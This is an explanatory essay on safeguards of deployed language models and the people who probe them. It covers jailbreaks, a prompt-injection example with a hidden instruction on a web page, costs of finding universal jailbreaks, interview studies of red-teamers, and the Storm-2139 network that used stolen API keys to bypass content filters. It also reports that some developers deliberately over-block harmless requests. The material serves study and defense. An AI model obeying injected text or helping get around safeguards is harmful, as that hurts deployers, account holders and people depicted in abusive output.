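# Why researchers and attackers probe the safeguards of deployed language models, and the norms they follow

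## Deployed language models, their safeguards and the people who test them

A language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. A deployed model is one that the public or paying customers can already use, together with the product around it, including the chat window, the company's settings and the software that detects abuse. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made such products familiar, and Anthropic, Google and others now sell competing products. A safeguard is anything these companies put in place to try to prevent some uses of their models, such as getting help with making weapons or breaking into computers. Probing means deliberately testing where a safeguard fails, with or without the developer's permission.

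People have probed deployed language models since the first products were released. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), an interview study of people who attack language models, recounts that users filled Twitter and Reddit with screenshots of ChatGPT breaking its rules, and that each time a large technology company released a new model, people publicly described its failures within hours.

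### The layers of safeguards

Developers combine several safeguards, an approach security engineers call defense in depth. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), about the company's model Claude Fable 5, describes several mechanisms that are each imperfect alone but together make misuse very difficult.

The innermost layer is training. After a model has learned to produce text, its developer trains it further to decline certain requests. OpenAI publishes the behavior it is aiming for in a document called the Model Spec, which separates a small set of hard rules that no user can switch off from a larger set of defaults that users can change. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI concedes that no training process can cover every case that comes up in real use, and that a model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in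 new situations. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company reported that its model Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The other layers would still have to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve.

Standing instructions, usually called the system prompt, come next. The developer, or a business building on the developer's model, places this text ahead of every conversation. Because these instructions can conflict with what a user asks, OpenAI trains its models to follow a "chain of command" that gives each instruction a level of authority. The model should follow a hard rule against helping a user make a bomb, but it should generally set aside its default against abusive language if a user asks for a mocking "roast". The system prompt need not be secret. Anthropic publishes its own and does not try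 to stop people from coaxing Claude into revealing it.

A third layer consists of classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that screen the model's inputs and outputs and block whatever looks dangerous. They sometimes miss dangerous requests and sometimes block harmless ones, so Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this zone the "safety margin", and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, an earlier version of the company's system raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. The company invited outsiders to break that version, and they found one jailbreak that worked across many kinds of forbidden question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes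 the replacement system and reports that, in more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break through, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in the detail that an unprotected model would give.

The last layer of safeguards applies to accounts. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers over past conversations to find jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks, and it exempts some users from the live filters. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it rates as higher risk. The legal basis is the usage policy, which lists what a company forbids. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains that breaking the usage policy also breaks the terms of service, so the company can close the account or go to court.

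Longpre and colleagues point out that when a request fails, an outside researcher often cannot tell whether a separate filter blocked it, the model declined, or the user interface cut the answer off.

### Why people can find the boundary only by trying

A language model's refusals depend on billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can tell by reading those numbers which requests the model will answer. In ordinary software, by contrast, an engineer can usually look up the rule that decides who gets access.

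A model can also refuse a request one day and answer the same request the next, because chance affects its replies. The model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the product draws one fragment at a time from those probabilities until the reply is complete. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most likely fragment.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four models the same 876 harmful requests, 20 times per model, varying only the temperature and the seed number that fixes the random draws. Another language model sorted the 70,080 replies into refusals, partial answers and full answers. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got more than one kind of reply. The kind of reply varied most for requests for copyrighted text and hardly at all for requests about self-harm, which suggests that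 models are less consistent where the rule itself is unclear. For one of the models, a single try agreed with the verdict from repeated tries 92.5% of the time.

These percentages are not a reliable guide to ChatGPT or Claude, because Larsen tested small models that anyone can download, with no classifiers around them, and some of the apparent switches between refusing and complying were sorting errors. But commercial products also draw their replies at random, so one refusal or one failure is weak evidence of how often a safeguard fails.

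The other difficulty is that language models accept requests in ordinary language. Fooling an image-recognition system or removing a manufacturer's restrictions from a phone used to require specialized skills. Inie and colleagues observe that a chatbot can be attacked in plain sentences, and they cite a 92-participant experiment in which people with no computing background jailbroke language models. An attacker can vary a request endlessly by changing its wording, language, pretext or the conversation leading up to it, so a developer can test only a sample of the variations. Anthropic says it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

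Testers therefore tend to measure how much work it takes to break a model's safeguards. They often measure the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak, which works across many kinds of forbidden request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, likens it to a recipe that reliably yields accurate, harmful information, rather than a one-off toxic remark. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says the institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The effort varied enormously, though. For two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. Those figures are for biological misuse, one of the best-defended subjects, and the institute often found safeguards on other subjects much easier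 to break.

More recent results have improved for only some developers. In the spring of 2026, the institute's testers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the cyberattack domain, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. That July, the nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks against four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI needed just $58 to develop an attack on xAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by its method would cost more than $14,000. It held back some known attacks and did not test every existing one, so the two strong results show only that these methods did not break those models.

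### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to break its developer's rules and give what its safeguards should withhold. For example, one challenge at a public contest in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference, was to get a chatbot to disclose a credit card number. The number was fake, as CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean* notes, so contestants who got it beat a safeguard without hurting anyone.

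Prompt injection has a different victim, because a third party plants text that makes the model act against the person using it. Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarize a web page about baking bread, and the page's owner has hidden a line telling AI assistants to praise one brand of flour. The user gets an advertisement instead of a summary and may never find out why. This example is a nuisance, but the same technique could lead to theft if the assistant can read its user's email or spend money.

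People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", complained in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (2024) that writers kept using it when they meant jailbreaking. His definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, depend on how the software is built. Prompt injection requires an application that joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt from its developer. He named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. His definition is slightly wider than the one based on the victim, because it includes cases where the user supplies the untrusted text and only the developer is harmed. The victim matters more for questions about motives and norms, because a person can jailbreak a chatbot alone out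 of curiosity, but prompt injection requires a victim other than the attacker.

Both attacks exploit the fact that a model receives its instructions and the text it reads as a single stream. Developers label the parts, but the labels do not guarantee that the model will treat them differently. In 2026, Willison reported on experiments by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which models could not reliably tell privileged text from untrusted text.

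Harmful output is induced if the user tried to obtain it, whether by a jailbreak or just by asking, and spontaneous if the user did not.

### Where the term "red teaming" comes from

Organized probing is usually called red teaming, which means testing a system by playing its adversary to find and fix its weaknesses. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the color to Kriegsspiel, an early nineteenth-century Prussian army tabletop war game in which blue pieces stood for Prussia's forces and red for the enemy's. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency applied the idea to computers by having independent evaluators attack classified systems as an enemy would.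 Commercial security firms later sold the same service, at first often under the name "tiger team".

The US standards agency NIST defines a red team in computer security as a group authorized to simulate attacks on an organization's systems, as WTOP's *Red teaming, the Cold War-era tactic now used to test cybersecurity defenses* (2026) reports. AI researchers borrowed the term but loosened the requirement for authorization. Longpre and colleagues apply it to outside testers of released models whether or not the developer has consented. Much of the later argument about norms stems from this change.

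Red teaming narrowed in scope as the term spread. Military red teams questioned whole plans, and computer security teams might test door locks and whether staff could be fooled. AI red teaming has mostly meant typing prompts into a chatbot. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, considers this closer to stress-testing software than to simulating a real intruder. Majumdar and colleagues object that this approach misses failures arising from the wider system and its users. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) recommends that AI testers adopt the formal rules of engagement that security teams use, but it also concedes that flaws in AI systems often cannot be patched, which disrupts the usual practice of reporting a flaw and waiting for the fix.

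### Who does the probing

Hobbyists came first, and many had no professional connection to AI. The 28 people whom Inie and colleagues interviewed in December 2022 and January 2023 included professors, software engineers, an artist, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. A few prolific hobbyists built public collections of jailbreaks that model developers came to consult.

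Academics probe safeguards to publish their findings. Longpre and colleagues list dozens of weaknesses that outside researchers found in released models, including safeguards that worked less well in languages with little written material online. Security professionals bring habits from their field, such as expecting a company to accept a report of a flaw and act on it. Some testers work by arrangement with the developer. The UK AI Security Institute stress-tests safeguards with the leading companies, and Anthropic takes reports of possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with independent security researchers.

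Criminals want the output itself and have no reason to tell anyone how they got it. FAR.AI says people have already used models to help plan terrorist attacks and design explosive devices. Such people do not need to beat the best safeguards, because if one company's model refuses, they can try another's.

All these people can look much the same to the developer. OpenAI notes that a model has only the conversation to go on, which rarely shows the user's intent or full situation. Anthropic faces this problem when customers ask Fable 5 to help attack computer systems, which is routine work for a hired security tester but a crime for an intruder. The company writes that the difference is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". It decided to block such requests from everyone until it can better limit access to people it can trust.

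## Why people attacked early chatbots: interviews with 28 of them

The most detailed evidence on why the first people to attack chatbots did it comes from interviews with 28 of them. Inie and colleagues conducted the interviews within about two months of ChatGPT's release and published the results in the journal PLOS ONE in January 2025. One of the researchers told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that they wanted to find out what drove this "communal limit-testing".

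The activity had no settled name at the time. Six participants called it prompt engineering, four called it red teaming and four called it prompt injection, while others offered "scrying", "alchemy" and "spellcasting". The researchers chose "red teaming" only after analyzing the interviews.

### How the researchers found and questioned people

Inie and colleagues began with purposive sampling, which means picking people for what they are likely to know. They approached those who posted most about jailbreaks in the busiest Slack, Discord and Twitter forums. They also used snowball sampling, asking each interviewee to suggest others. The community was small, and one participant put its active core at "maybe at most like a dozen people on Twitter".

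The video calls totaled 1,603 minutes, a little under an hour each. The interviewers did not tell participants the aims of the study until the end. They also asked participants to share their screens and attack a model live, since people often know how to do things they cannot easily describe.

The researchers then tagged the transcript passages that seemed important with short labels. They applied 265 tags to more than 2,000 passages, sorted most of the tags into 16 groups, and used these to build a single account of why people attack models, how they do it and what happens as a result. In this method, which social scientists call grounded theory, researchers start without a hypothesis, develop one from what participants say, and stop recruiting when further interviews add little new.

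A grounded theory can show that a motive exists and how people who have it describe it, but not how common it is. Inie and colleagues accept this and mostly avoid giving numbers. In their paper, "most" means more than 14 of the 28 participants, "many" or "several" means 7 to 13, and "some" means 4 to 6.

One step in the analysis calls for caution because it let an interviewee help decide how to describe the group. After tagging three interviews, the two original authors invited one of those three interviewees to help tag the rest, because they valued his knowledge of certain social questions. The acknowledgments thank Jonathan Stray, one of the paper's three authors, as a participant.

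### Curiosity, fun and worry

Inie and colleagues divide motives into intrinsic ones, where people do something because they enjoy it or find it interesting, and extrinsic ones, where they do it for a reward. Most participants had mainly intrinsic motives and attacked models in their own time.

Curiosity was one motive. A participant described wondering whether a model would do a particular thing, then falling into "a trance state of trial and error" for an hour or two.

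Most participants also attacked chatbots for fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" said one. Another couldn't get a chatbot to write a fight scene between Tolkien's Tom Bombadil and Marvel's Drax. He asked instead for a story in which they discussed their inner feelings, and liked it better.

Many also worried about what would happen if nobody attacked the models openly. One did not want Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, or anyone else to think the company had its models under control. He wanted people to know that a clever opponent could make them "break down immediately".

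Participants often disagreed with the press about which harms mattered. Several doubted that offensive language, which got much of the attention, did much damage, particularly when the only person who saw it had gone looking for it. They were more concerned about misinformation, automated hacking and products that anyone could take over by typing into them. Someone showed one participant a website that generated illustrated children's stories, and he explained how an attack on it would work. The other person tried it, and the site began producing pictures of beheadings.

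The extrinsic motives were money, career and attention. Some participants attacked models for a living, on company red teams or as researchers, and others hoped to. One gave what they called a banal answer: "I want somebody to hire me to do this." A language researcher felt that he had "better start understanding what is going on here quick" if he wanted to keep working in his field.

Many participants mentioned social credit. One had asked ChatGPT to rewrite the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*, and estimated that 100,000 people had seen the result. This motive is hard to separate from fun. A participant who used to do improvised comedy said that publishing his results and answering the people who responded were part of the play.

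### What they were trying to get

The researchers distinguish goals from motives. A goal is a result that someone can work toward and check, and the participants' goals fell into three groups.

Some people played games in which they tried to get the model to say a particular forbidden thing, such as a recipe for methamphetamine, suggestions for crimes, instructions for raising the dead, or a way to turn the world into paper clips (a well-known thought experiment about a machine pursuing a trivial goal). One participant set these games for his friends and family. Instructions for raising the dead have no practical use, so in games like that one the answer only served to show who had won.

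Others wanted material to share, such as posts, blog articles and art. Still others, both hobbyists and professionals, wanted to discover risks. They looked for bias against groups of people, toxic language, false statements, and security holes such as leaked passwords. One participant publicized prompt injection because it had no fix, and he wanted developers to understand that "there are some applications that you shouldn't build".

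### Five traits and a few customs

Inie and colleagues settled on "red teaming" because of five traits that they found in the interviews.

- **Limit-seeking.** People look for the edge of what a model will do and try to get past it. One participant defined red teaming as getting a model to do something "that its creators did not want". The most common metaphor was a fortress, with walls, guards and back doors. The same people also used chatbots for ordinary purposes, such as finding the perfect recipe for crunchy sweet potato fries, and the researchers set those uses aside.
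- **Non-malicious.** No participant reported wanting to hurt anyone or break the law. In this, the researchers note, they resemble military and security red teams.
- **Manual.** A person writes each attack. Programs that generated attacks existed by the time the paper came out, but the researchers wanted to study people doing it by hand.
- **A team effort.** People borrow one another's prompts, alter them and post the results, although few belong to a formal team.
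- **An "alchemist mindset".** People mix things together and see what happens, without a theory of why it works. "It's just magic, and you're just messing around with things you don't understand," said one. He thought this attitude kept people from believing their own hype about the models.

The group's customs came largely from working together in public. People shared their findings on Twitter, Reddit, Discord, Slack and TikTok. Professionals from different companies had an invitation-only Slack, but they watched the hobbyists closely. One professional team started with an academic framework, then went "back to square one" and did what Twitter users had been doing for months.

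Participants were careful about giving credit. One, who had compiled a popular collection of jailbreaks, was anxious for the interviewers to know that most of the examples came from other people.

Most of the interviewees kept poor records, and many felt guilty about it. One relied on "various Apple notes", and another called his notes "a jumbled mess". A few kept better records, including one who scored models in a spreadsheet. Much of what the community knew therefore existed only as scattered screenshots, which show that a model failed once but not how many times it refused first.

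Only one participant recalled being criticized for publishing jailbreaks, and only once, by someone who thought he was making them more popular. This is a serious objection, because a public post informs the developer and everyone else at the same time. But developers did read the posts, and participants saw attacks stop working from week to week. Open sharing thus worked as a crude way to report flaws, though it gave developers no time to fix them before others could use them. Participants also noticed that the repaired models gave blander answers, and one said they had an "incurable LinkedIn brain condition".

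### How far the findings reach

The interviews are good evidence that curiosity, fun and worry led people to attack chatbots, but much weaker evidence that people who attack chatbots mean well.

The main problem is that Inie and colleagues define red teaming as inherently non-malicious and exclude attacks that people do not share openly. Someone who secretly jailbroke ChatGPT to write scam emails would fall outside this definition, and would also have been missed by the study, which recruited from public forums. The researchers acknowledge that nobody was likely to confess a crime to them. Even the honest participants were describing their own motives, and those who enjoy attention have some reason to talk about the public good instead.

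The sample was also mostly male, with 24 of the 28 participants listed as male. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, and only four agreed to take part. They guess that men are more drawn to tinkering with technology, but the refusals account for part of the gap, and the interviews cannot show whether those who declined had different motives.

A survey can reach people who never post online. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) screened 3,270 UK adults in the summer of 2024, matched to the population by age, gender and ethnicity. They analyzed answers from 906 people who used a chatbot at least once a week, asking whether a chatbot had ever refused a task, whether they had tried to get the answer anyway, and why. About a quarter had tried to get around a refusal. Since roughly 36% of the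 people screened were weekly users, this is about one UK adult in eleven.

In Grosse and Ebert's survey, people often jailbroke chatbots out of curiosity, for fun or to find information. Curiosity and play therefore motivate people well beyond the few dozen enthusiasts of 2022. But the people seeking information wanted the answer itself, a motive that hardly appears in the interviews. Many of them may just have been annoyed by a mistaken refusal. The survey's definition of jailbreaking is broad enough to include rewording a harmless question and asking it again, and Grosse and Ebert doubt that jailbreaking should be treated only as a security problem. The survey cannot identify respondents who wanted the information for a crime, because they would have had little reason to admit it.

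### When testing became research

By the mid-2020s many testers were graduate students. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who make or use red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts meant to provoke harmful output. Fifteen were PhD students, and all 22 had a background in computer science.

Some of the old motives remained. One participant became interested after seeing Reddit users share ChatGPT's detailed answers about robbery. Another came across an online forum where people discussed how to "tame" a humanlike chatbot, and then collected their posts as data to study.

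Other motives came from academic life. Participants wanted to fill technical gaps, apply methods they already knew, or check models against the European Union's AI Act. One had started by entering a competition. Several cared most about repairing flaws after finding them. Technical novelty carried prestige, and one participant felt that rewriting prompts, which Inie's participants had spent whole afternoons doing, "does not contribute much in terms of technology".

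The work had also changed. Twenty of the 22 treated red teaming as a search problem, in which the task is to efficiently find prompts that succeed among an enormous number of possible ones, without repeatedly finding the same one. Many researchers now automate this search, so "manual" no longer describes the field. Measures of coverage, diversity and success have also replaced the "alchemist mindset", at least partly.

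Record-keeping improved, although Alvarado Garcia and colleagues recruited through published datasets, so they were bound to find people who kept records. People who reused a shared dataset usually adopted its maker's idea of what counts as harm, which was a new difficulty. One participant found that a popular dataset mostly contained rewordings of the same few harmful actions. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from a different dataset because he disagreed with how its makers had labeled them.

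The testers' view of harm was narrow in other ways. Nineteen of the 22 studied only single requests, not longer conversations, and none had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming. The researchers think this leads testers to overlook harms to particular groups, such as teenagers. The interviews support this for these 22 people, but industry testers may work differently. Only three of the 16 industry testers the researchers invited agreed to talk.

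One tester said that OpenAI had cut off his lab's access to its models because the lab's safety research, which involved generating and evaluating harmful text, broke the usage terms.

### When testing became a job

Paid testers work under pressures that hobbyists do not have. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China, including company testers, contractors, university researchers and a product manager. More than half had less than a year of experience, and only two were women.

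Employers often decided what their testers could look for, while hobbyists could pursue anything odd they noticed. At one social media company, a tester worked on a four-person team checking an AI system that wrote comments under users' posts. Each member had a set of keywords to monitor, and the team discussed only those keywords.

Employers did not always want testers to succeed. One contractor's team got a model to fabricate entertaining news stories about weather disasters. Managers at first thought the stories might work as social media promotion, but later became furious and ordered the team to stop the attacks. "They want the blue team to win," the contractor said, meaning the defenders. In several organizations, the same people attacked the system and then proposed the repairs. This saves money, but it also gives testers a reason to prefer flaws they know how to fix.

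Eleven of the 15 testers in Ren and colleagues' main study had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available. One company recruited especially aggressive users, people much like the early hobbyists, to attack its systems alongside the professionals.

When interviewers asked who the testing was meant to protect, testers gave vague and varied answers, including teenagers, gullible people, and the customers of a shopping site. They could find their work meaningful without knowing clearly who benefited from it.

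### The strain of the work

Inie's participants mostly chose their own targets and stopped when they got bored. Paid testers may spend every working day trying to make models produce violent, sexual or hateful material, and several researchers worry about how this affects them.

Content moderators review disturbing posts on social media, but a tester has to help create disturbing material. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) describes the skill this requires as an "antagonistic imagination", and warns that using it can cause moral injury, which is distress from doing something that violates one's own moral code. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, give the example of a tester who adopts the outlook and coded language of white supremacists to see whether a model will write racist material. They list guilt, nightmares, poor sleep and intrusive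 thoughts among the problems testers have reported. Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who had done such testing, wrote in the Boston Globe in January 2024 that it took "a deep emotional toll".

There is little direct evidence for these claims, however. A main source, *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 67 people and interviewed 22 in the summer of 2023, most of them moderators or data labelers. Only nine of the survey respondents and seven of the interviewees did any red teaming, and most of those did other content work too, so it is hard to tell which part of the job caused the problems.

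To fill the gap, Pendse and colleagues point to research on soldiers who have killed and on slaughterhouse workers, who suffer from having taken an active part in the violence. A closer comparison is an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual character. They showed signs of stress although they knew she did not exist, and they still showed some signs when she communicated only by text. The experiment makes it plausible that attacking a chatbot can be upsetting, but it cannot show how many testers suffer lasting harm. Pendse and colleagues also note that testers in a study by Anthropic felt positively about their tasks.

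Secrecy may make the strain worse. Companies encourage or require testers to keep their findings confidential, so testers lose the public credit that many early hobbyists enjoyed. Many testers are also not regular employees and may lack benefits that cover mental health care. Most of the suggested remedies are simple, such as warning testers about the material, letting them refuse topics and encouraging breaks.

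The effects can be mixed even within a single session. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 South Koreans to provoke language models into repeating stereotypes about their own group. The participants had attended universities outside Seoul, which many Koreans look down on. Each session lasted at least two hours and paid $38. The researchers measured participants' mood, self-esteem and awareness of stigma before and after the session.

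Participants used their experience of discrimination to work out where the models might be biased. The work caused stress and led some to think badly of their group, but it also gave them a sense of agency, because they saw themselves as protecting others from the same treatment. Their motive resembles the concern about harm that Inie and colleagues found, except that these testers had suffered the harm they were trying to prevent.

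It also complicates the case for automation, because software could spare people the exposure but has no experience of discrimination to draw on. Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues organized a workshop on how to test at a larger scale without losing human expertise or harming the testers (*Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation*, 2026).

Kim and colleagues took precautions that many employers might not. They warned applicants about the offensive material and turned away seven who showed certain symptoms of trauma, giving them information about counseling. Their results therefore come from people they judged able to cope with a single session, while a paid tester may do the same work for months.

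## Why criminals break safeguards: the network that resold access to Microsoft's AI services

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people, accusing them of breaking into its AI services to make sexual images of celebrities and other forbidden material. It calls the network Storm-2139. Most of the public evidence comes from Microsoft's posts and its *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025), so this section largely reflects Microsoft's side of the case.

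### How the network worked

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service lets businesses build OpenAI's models into their own software. The people Microsoft sued used it to access DALL·E, which makes pictures from written descriptions. DALL·E has some of the same safeguards as a chatbot, including classifiers and a usage policy, though it is not a language model.

A customer's software proves its identity with an API key, a string of 52 letters and numbers that works like a password. Anyone who has the key can use the service at the customer's expense. Programmers sometimes leave keys in code they publish, and thieves write programs to look for them.

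In July 2024, Microsoft's AI incident team noticed that someone was using a stolen key to make sexualized pictures of celebrities. Microsoft says the team canceled the key but then saw more stolen keys appear on an anonymous message board known for hateful material. The keys belonged to several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft said in public posts that the keys had been scraped from public sources, but in court it said it did not know exactly how the defendants had obtained all of them.

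Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the network's members into creators, providers and users. The creators wrote two main tools: a simple screen where users could type a description and get a picture, and a relay that passed each request to Microsoft with a stolen key attached and saved the resulting picture on a computer in Virginia. The providers adapted these tools and sold access to the users who typed in the requests, often at several price levels, with detailed instructions for making forbidden images.

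The roles seem to have overlapped. Microsoft's diagram of the network shows one man as a provider, but according to the court papers, he controlled the website and code for the image generator.

Because of this division of labor, a user did not need to know how to steal a key or write code. Microsoft calls Storm-2139 an "AI-abuse-as-a-service" provider. Other criminals already worked this way. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's cases, includes several businesses that sold ready-made kits for stealing passwords.

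Nobody has published a reliable count of the network's customers. An anonymous tipster told Microsoft's lawyers that one relay had more than 3,500 users, but the tipster may have been a member trying to get rivals into trouble. The amended complaint lists only seven users, and a Microsoft article from May 2025 gives the number as ten.

### What the users wanted and whom they harmed

According to Microsoft, the network made thousands of abusive images of celebrities, women and people of color. Many were sexually explicit, and others were violent or hateful. Microsoft kept the images, the requests and the celebrities' names out of its court filings to avoid spreading the material further.

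Three of the seven listed users don't fit this description. They appear to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark. Microsoft accuses them of using stolen access but found no sign that they made anything its rules forbid. The company alleges that the defendants acted partly to avoid paying for the service, and that may have been these three users' only motive. If so, they had to bypass the access controls on someone else's account but apparently didn't need to bypass the content filters.

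The people in the pictures suffered the most serious harm. Courtney Gregoire, Microsoft's chief digital safety officer, says victims of such images, real or synthetic, often spend their lives trying to get the images out of circulation. The customers whose keys the network stole lost money because its requests used up their account balances. Microsoft spent months investigating and making repairs.

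### The laws Microsoft invoked

The original complaint, filed on December 19, 2024, relied on four federal laws and two kinds of claim under Virginia law, as CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reported. The amended complaint keeps them all.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing computers without authorization, and Microsoft argues that using a stolen key counts as unauthorized access. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works or supplying tools to do so. The Lanham Act protects trademarks, and Microsoft says it applies because the pictures carried hidden data naming Microsoft as their source. The Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act lets victims sue members of a criminal enterprise. The Virginia claims are for interfering with Microsoft's computers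 and customer contracts.

Microsoft's case is mainly about stolen access and the tools for exploiting it. None of its claims depends on the pictures being sexual or on the celebrities' lack of consent, so Microsoft could also sue the three users who don't seem to have made anything forbidden.

The copyright claim matters most to other people who test safeguards. Microsoft contends that its content-filtering software is a copyrighted work and that the defendants unlawfully circumvented it. As an alternative to its actual losses, the company asks for $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts, or between $500,000 and $6.25 million. A researcher who jailbreaks a model through her own paid account has not stolen a key, but she might still be liable if a court accepted that getting around a filter is enough to break copyright law. This kind of uncertainty is one reason researchers have asked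 for legal protection.

### What has happened since

In January 2025 the court unsealed the complaint. Masada announced in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that a court order had let Microsoft seize a website the network depended on. Members began guessing which of them were the unnamed defendants. Some posted personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers, and several suspected members wrote to the lawyers to blame one another.

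These quarrels helped Microsoft identify people. In February 2025 it named four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified one person in Illinois and another in Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois but kept the right to bring them again. That May, Microsoft said it was referring other people to law enforcement agencies in the United States and elsewhere.

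There has been little public news of the case since. A July 2026 version of Microsoft's list of cases includes seized domains but no arrest or judgment in connection with Storm-2139. It does include arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt over two password-stealing services.

Microsoft says its lawsuit strongly deterred the network's members, but its evidence is mostly that they panicked and informed on each other. This is good evidence that the lawsuit disrupted the network, but weaker evidence that the members stopped. Microsoft told the court that the defendants would probably resume if they got more stolen keys. Schneier, in *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme*, was "not sure this will matter in the end" but called the lawsuit a positive move.

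### What other malicious users ask for

Storm-2139's users mostly wanted pictures that the service would normally refuse to make, but many other criminals want help with ordinary office work. The best evidence for this comes from OpenAI's threat reports, which describe accounts the company has banned.

Fraud is a common aim. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group, very likely in Cambodia, that ran a fake dating agency aimed at Indonesian men. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements and flirtatious messages, to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, and to help with their website, their accounts and daily reports on each victim. One user who asked for tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer".

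A second group posed as lawyers who could recover money people had lost in earlier scams. It generated some plainly deceptive material, including a fake bar association membership card, but it most often asked for translations of messages to and from victims, sometimes into "American English" or the style of a lawyer. Most of these messages would be hard for a translation tool to flag, since a real law firm might send similar ones.

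Scams of this kind continued through the summer. In August 2026, TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI had banned accounts in Poipet, Cambodia, used for romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police calls.

Others want to influence public opinion while hiding who they are. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described accounts, probably from China, that wrote comments blaming AI data centers for higher household electricity bills. Many Americans sincerely hold that opinion. The comments were deceptive because of who posted them, which the model could not have detected from the text. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described accounts that promoted a supposed think tank in Israel, apparently to small audiences.

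In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two more campaigns. One was a Russian effort to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), and ran a research center whose local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Huo's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reported that the operators also used the chatbot to update their bosses. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) adds that these internal reports were the main use, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see the operators creating campaign material with its models.

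Another aim is to break into computers. *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026) describes attacks on servers in which AI sped up the intrusion. Requests for this kind of help are more likely to look dangerous, although a hired security tester may make the same ones.

### How often criminals need to defeat a safeguard

These cases show that a criminal can get useful help from a model without a jailbreak, but they don't show how often this happens. OpenAI chooses which cases to publish and can describe only the accounts it has caught. People who make only ordinary-looking requests are probably the hardest to catch, so published cases may make jailbreaks seem more necessary than they are.

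Some users had to get around restrictions on who could use a service. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, so the operators of the Latin American campaign used VPNs, which hide a user's location. Storm-2139's members used stolen keys. Neither method requires tricking the model into answering a forbidden question.

A refusal also may not stop the larger plan. OpenAI banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The wider effort appeared to involve at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and it used other AI models, especially Chinese ones.

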